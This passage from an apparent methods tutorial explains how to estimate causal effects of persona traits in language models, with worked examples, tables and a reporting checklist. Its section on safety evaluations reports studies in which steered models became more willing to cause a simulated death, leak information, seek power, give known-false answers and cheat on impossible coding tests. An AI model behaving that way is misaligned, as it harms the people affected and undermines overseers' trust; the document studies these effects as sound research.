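If the exclusion restriction holds, *gd* is zero and the division gives *b* exactly. Otherwise the estimate is off by *gd* ÷ *a*. A weak persona is therefore risky, because dividing by a small *a* magnifies the error from any side effect. *Common Methods for Performing Mendelian Randomization* (Teumer, 2018) gives the same formula for medical studies that use inherited gene variants as instruments. For example, variants of the gene *GCKR* are associated with both kidney function and blood lipids, so a researcher who used them to estimate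 how kidney function affects blood pressure would probably pick up an effect of lipids as well.

Suppose a warm prompt raises a model's warmth by 40 points on a 100-point scale and its error rate by 8 percentage points. Dividing 8 by 40 gives 0.20 percentage points of error per point of warmth. But if the prompt also raises sycophancy by 20 points, and each of those points adds 0.25 percentage points of error, then sycophancy accounts for 5 of the 8 percentage points. That leaves 3 for warmth, or 0.075 per point, so the simple division overstates the effect of warmth by a factor of nearly three.

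Sycophancy counts as a side effect here only if the prompt increased it directly. If the added warmth made the model more sycophantic, the extra errors are a consequence of warmth and belong in *b*. *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) makes a similar distinction for experiments that give people information to change their beliefs. An emotional reaction to the information breaks the exclusion restriction if it changes people's actions directly, but not if it only affects what they come to believe. A researcher can't tell by measuring sycophancy whether the prompt increased it directly or through warmth. A prompt that made the model equally warm without making it sycophantic would at least show that warmth doesn't always cause sycophancy.

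When the trait and the outcome are both yes-or-no, the exclusion restriction has a testable consequence. *Instrumental Variables* explains that the instrument's effect on the outcome can't be larger than its effect on the cause, provided that it never pushes the cause in the wrong direction. If a prompt raises the share of warm answers by 5 percentage points but the error rate by 8, warmth can't be the only way the prompt causes errors. A prompt with a large effect on warmth can easily pass this test even if it also causes errors in other ways, so passing is only weak evidence that the restriction holds.

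The division also relies on measuring the trait accurately. *On the Statistical Analysis of Experiments With Manipulation Checks* recommends instrumental-variable analysis to psychologists who want to estimate the effect of a mental state rather than the effect of the procedure meant to induce it. Its example is a replication of research on ego depletion, the idea that exerting self-control leaves people with less of it. The replication found no effect, but critics pointed out that the manipulation had only partly worked. An instrumental-variable analysis that allowed for this still found no effect.

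*A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* shows how an inaccurate check can distort the estimated effect. In an experiment on spotting false news, participants read ten tips and then answered three questions about them. About 82% answered each question correctly, but only 66% answered all three correctly. Someone who missed one question may still have used the tips, so dividing the effect by 0.66 probably exaggerates it. The paper's method estimated that the tips had reached more than 66% of people, and it produced smaller effect estimates than the standard instrumental-variable analysis.

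That method needs three checks whose errors are unrelated among people whom the treatment affected to the same degree. Three judge models reading the same answers would probably not meet this requirement, because all three might mistake exclamation marks for warmth. One judge model, a panel of people and a behavioural task would be more likely to meet it.

### Reporting a range when the side effect is uncertain

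A researcher can usually measure how much sycophancy rose but may not know how many errors each point of increase causes. She can still report how the estimate changes with the number she assumes. *Plausibly Exogenous Instruments in Probit Models* (2026) starts from the premise that the exclusion restriction rarely holds exactly, and examines how large an instrument's direct effect would have to be for the estimated effect to lose statistical significance or change sign.

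In the invented experiment, *b* = 0.20 − 0.5*g*. If the 95% confidence interval for the rise in errors is 6 to 10 percentage points, and we treat the changes in warmth and sycophancy as known exactly, the results are:

| Errors per point of sycophancy (*g*) | Rise in errors due to sycophancy | Errors per point of warmth (*b*) | 95% interval for *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.25 |
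| 0.10 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 0.075 | 0.025 to 0.125 |
| 0.30 | 6 | 0.05 | 0 to 0.10 |
| 0.40 | 8 | 0 | −0.05 to 0.05 |

The effect of warmth stops being significant when *g* reaches 0.30, and it changes sign above 0.40. Readers who think sycophancy is more harmful than that can reject the conclusion, and the source of the disagreement is clear. If a separate experiment on sycophancy puts *g* between 0.10 and 0.30, the researcher should report an effect of 0.05 to 0.15 per point of warmth, or 0 to 0.20 after allowing for sampling error. This range accounts only for the side effects she has measured.

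Using several prompts can narrow the range. Medical researchers often have many gene variants that affect the same exposure, and Teumer describes a way to compare them called Egger regression. Applied to personas, it plots each prompt's effect on errors against its effect on warmth and fits a straight line. For example:

| Rise in warmth | Rise in errors | Errors ÷ warmth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.40 |
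| 20 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 7 | 0.175 |

These points lie on the line errors = 3 + 0.10 × warmth. The intercept suggests that any of these prompts adds 3 percentage points of errors regardless of how much it changes warmth, perhaps by pulling the model away from its usual persona. The slope of 0.10 is the estimated effect of warmth, which is lower than the ratio of errors to warmth from any single prompt.

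The method works only if the prompts' side effects are unrelated to how much they raise warmth. Persona prompts will often violate this condition. Suppose every prompt raises sycophancy by half as much as it raises warmth, with the earlier values of *b* and *g*. Each point of warmth then comes with 0.075 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.20 percentage points of errors. The line passes through zero with that slope, and every prompt gives the same wrong estimate. To avoid this, the researcher needs prompts that raise warmth and sycophancy in proportions that differ from prompt to prompt.

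### The evidence for each claim

The three claims from the start of the running example now come with a definite list of requirements. Each row adds to the ones above it:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The prompt raises errors | The same questions and settings under both prompts; every answer included; enough answers to rule out chance |
| Expressed warmth raises errors | Blind readers find the answers warmer; deference, flattery and length are matched, varied separately or covered by a range; several wordings and a suitable placebo give similar results |
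| A warm disposition raises errors | Warmth appears in behaviour that the manipulation never mentioned and survives pressure; fine-tuning or steering has the same effect as prompting; the effect appears in quite different tasks |

*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) shows what the claim about expression involves. The researchers steered a model to vary one feature of its writing and then estimated that feature's effect. Simple comparisons were significantly biased because the feature came mixed with other content, so they had to adjust statistically for that content.

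*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) defines the effect of one attribute of a text as its average effect over all the ways the rest of the text could vary. Researchers can't measure the rest of the text completely, so they have to approximate it, and leaving out something important biases the estimate. The approximation also has to allow a fair comparison. If every warm answer is short and every neutral answer is long, adjustment cannot separate the effect of warmth from that of length, so the researcher needs some long warm answers and some short neutral ones.

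The claim about a disposition is the hardest to support, because a model can play a character without much else changing. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tested this on Llama 3.3 70B with historical characters such as Darwin. The researchers collected false statements that each character would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They then used a truth probe, a simple classifier trained to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's activations. The probe's scores are scaled so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

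They also tested behaviour. In one test, they presented the false claim as the model's own statement and had the user reply, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

| Training | Rise in truth score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
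| Training that causes emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training uses a written account of a character's voice and worldview, and trains the model on the character's reflections about itself. Emergent misalignment is the broad malice seen earlier in the model trained on insecure code. The researchers tested the misaligned model on different statements, including denials of historical atrocities, so its results aren't strictly comparable with the others. They also caution that the probe may track how plausible or coherent a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

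The ordinary fine-tuned models identified themselves as the character 98% of the time, yet they abandoned most of the character's beliefs after one mild objection. A researcher who saw only the first result might have claimed to have changed the model's worldview. A similar test for the warm assistant would have the user dismiss its kindness and then ask for help with something tedious. An assistant with a warm disposition should still be patient.

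### Measuring the whole persona

Sometimes you don't need to attribute an effect to a single trait. *Part 4*, a tutorial on the exclusion restriction, simulates an experiment in which people would pay $2.65 more for coffee with an eco-label, but about $0.70 of that comes from the labelled bag's more attractive design. Because the simulation assigns people to the two bags at random, the $2.65 is a valid estimate of the combined effect of the label and design, though it would be wrong to attribute all of it to the label.

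A company that sells the coffee in exactly that bag can use the $2.65 as it stands. Similarly, a company choosing between the warm and neutral prompts can use the total effect, and may reject the warm prompt because its error rate is six percentage points higher. The total effect is also safer to report, since it doesn't depend on a judgement about what warmth means.

The effect of a whole persona is less useful to anyone who wants to change the persona. Engineers asked to keep the friendly tone and remove the errors need to know whether the errors come from the tone, the brevity or the deference. Rewording the prompt also creates a new combination of traits, so the old estimate may no longer apply.

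### Personas in safety evaluations

Safety testers deciding whether a particular product is safe to release should run it with the system prompt it will have in use and measure the total effect. If they want to warn developers that a trait is dangerous in general, they need evidence about the trait itself.

A persona's name is a poor guide to its danger. Berczi and colleagues examined Thor, a persona that had appeared spontaneously in misaligned models trained by the UK's AI Security Institute. When given a system prompt that waived ethical constraints, one of those models called itself Thor all 8 times they asked its name, but refused all 40 overtly harmful requests. Across their tests, models adopted many personas deeply with little change in harmful behaviour, but no persona changed harmful behaviour unless the model also adopted its identity.

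A 2026 experiment illustrates how hard it can be to identify the cause of unsafe behaviour. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* used 270 pairs of prompts for Qwen3.6-27B. Both prompts in a pair gave the same task, but one said a script would check the answer and the other said a person would evaluate it. The researchers built a steering vector from these pairs and added it at one layer.

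Steering towards the automated grader made the model more willing to cause a man's death or leak information in simulated office scenarios. In a text adventure game, it sought more power and did more physical harm. On TruthfulQA, it gave more answers that it knew to be false, sometimes reasoning that common misconceptions are often the right answer on trivia tests. Steering towards the human grader mostly had the opposite effect.

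The pattern had exceptions, so "worse alignment" summarises several changes that didn't all go the same way. The model deceived and manipulated other characters less when steered towards the automated grader, and was slightly less likely to commit blackmail. In lower-confidence results, steering towards the human grader increased sycophancy and, on one benchmark, cheating on impossible coding tests.

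The researchers suggest that automated grading evokes a different persona, one the model may have learned during training on automatically scored tasks. They also consider a simpler explanation, that the vector changes only what the model expects to earn a high score, but they doubt it because there is no obvious reason a grading script would reward killing someone. A commenter proposed a more serious alternative, that Qwen may associate the word "human" with honesty and ethics, so subtracting the human-grader prompts adds a bad character. If so, the vector's effect on behaviour would not depend on any belief about grading, and the exclusion restriction would be false.

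The researchers partly answered this with another vector, built from prompts with a human grader and prompts that mentioned no grader. The commenter's explanation predicts that steering away from the human grader with this vector would increase misbehaviour in the office scenarios, but it did not. However, the test may not isolate the effect of the human grader, because the activation shifts produced by mentioning a human grader and an automated one had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Both may mostly represent the presence of a grader. If so, steering away from either would also steer away from being graded at all.

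Another commenter pointed out that the original prompts differed in both the grader and the criterion. The script checked for the correct answer, whereas the person rated how good the answer was. The commenter wrote prompts for all four combinations of grader and criterion, on 48 tasks, and used them to build one vector for machine versus human graders and another for correctness versus overall quality. The commenter removed the overlap between the two vectors before steering. The table shows how each measure changed when the dose went from −0.1 to +0.1. The reward-hacking gap is larger when the model satisfies a stated grading rule at the expense of a good answer.

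| Vector | Causing a death (percentage points) | Leaking (percentage points) | Reward-hacking gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +34 | +16 | +10 |
| Machine or human grader only | 0 | 0 | +11 |
| Correctness or quality only | +22 | +42 | −3 |
| Random | +6 | −16 | −1 |

Harmful acts in the office scenarios varied with the emphasis on correctness, while reward hacking varied with the type of grader, so "automated grading" can't be treated as a single cause of both. The original vector's effect on leaking was no larger than the random vector's and was distinctive only in its direction. At three times the dose, steering in the random vector's two directions gave leaking rates that differed by 46 percentage points, so we can learn little about strong steering from the office scenarios.

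The commenter also found almost no similarity (0.02) between the original vector and a vector contrasting ruthless with ethical behaviour. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the original vector contains a bad character, because vectors at right angles can still affect the same behaviour.

The experiment does not check the model's belief about who or what will grade its work, and one of the researchers remarked that Qwen doesn't often reason explicitly about the grader. To treat the vector as an instrument for that belief, the researchers would need to show that it changes the belief, and by how much. Without that amount, *a*, they have no denominator for estimating the belief's effect on behaviour. The result supports the claim that this vector changes harmful behaviour in this model. A developer who wants to know whether automatically graded tasks make models dangerous needs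 more evidence, such as the same effect from realistic prompts. The researchers' preliminary experiments with prompts pointed in the same direction as their steering results.

### Reusing a validated vector

A warmth vector validated under one system prompt may not work the same way under another. Researchers usually extract trait vectors while the model acts as its default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracted them again under other personas and found that the model represented the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently. These differences were consistent across traits and personas, and corresponded to differences in what steering did and how well probes worked.

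*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found that a vector for preferring a task, trained only on the default assistant, still affected choices under six personas. Going from the lowest steering strength to the highest raised the probability of choosing the steered task from about 0.05 to 0.95 on average, and by at least 0.81 for every persona.

However, the vector's effect on open-ended answers depended on the persona. It appeared to make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian. The researchers say it may track compliance with the persona prompt instead of preference. A vector can thus pass the same manipulation check under six personas while causing quite different off-target changes, and a strong effect in one test doesn't establish what it represents.

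Zhong (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, finds that a model's persona affects whether it expresses a refusal, so treating refusal as a single isolated direction misses part of how it works. The effectiveness of a steering vector can also depend on the model. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested vectors for writing styles in two models. Vectors for bullet points and a formal tone were among the ten most effective in both, while vectors for rhyme and screenplay format were among the ten least effective. Others, such as the emoji vector, did well in only one of the models.

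A vector is validated only for the model, layer, dose range and system prompt it was tested with. A researcher who validated a warmth vector in a general assistant and wants to use it in a tax adviser should repeat the manipulation and discriminant checks with the tax adviser's prompt, and a small pilot is enough to detect a large failure.

### A reporting checklist

Batzner and colleagues turned their review of 63 persona studies into a transparency checklist with six parts: application, population, data source, ecological validity, reproducibility and generalisability. Ecological validity means that the experiment resembles the real situation it is meant to inform. In 60% of the studies, researchers constructed the whole interaction in a way unlikely to match how people use language models. For instance, users seldom introduce themselves with a list of survey answers.

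The review also found that 70% of the studies linked to a code repository, but some repositories held only a few sample personas or incomplete scripts. Researchers often didn't compare their results with established baselines. None of the 63 papers explained how the researchers' own backgrounds might have affected their choices. The review searched only leading AI conferences for papers with the word "persona" in the title or abstract, so practice elsewhere may differ.

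Batzner and colleagues designed their questions mainly for personas that represent people. The questions cover whom a persona stands for and where it came from, but not whether it changed the intended trait. The checklist below keeps the parts of theirs that apply to any manipulated persona and adds the evidence needed for a causal claim:

| Part of the study | What to report |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The task, the intended setting, and the users or population that the results should apply to |
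| Trait | Its definition, with facets, neighbouring traits and evidence against it |
| Manipulation | Every prompt, training set or vector in full; the exact model version, layer, dose and sampling settings; which parts another model wrote |
| Selection | How many prompts, vectors and doses the researchers tried, and how they chose among them before seeing the outcome |
| Manipulation check | The change in the target trait on at least two kinds of measure, and who or what did the scoring |
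| Discriminant checks | Changes in neighbouring traits, length, refusals and coherence, including those that were close to zero |
| Negative controls | What should have stayed the same, the smallest change that would matter, and evidence that the control could have detected it |
| Comparisons | Results for no persona, a matched placebo and an unrelated persona, or the reason for leaving one out |
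| Main result | The total effect with every answer included, for each wording and on average |
| Effect of the trait | The range of estimates for plausible side effects, and the size of side effect that would reduce the estimate to zero |
| Realism | How the conversations differ from real use, and whether the persona could occur outside the experiment |
| Materials | Code, complete answers and judge instructions, so that others can rescore them |
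| Conclusion | Whether the claim concerns the prompt, the expressed trait or the disposition, and the models and tasks it covers |
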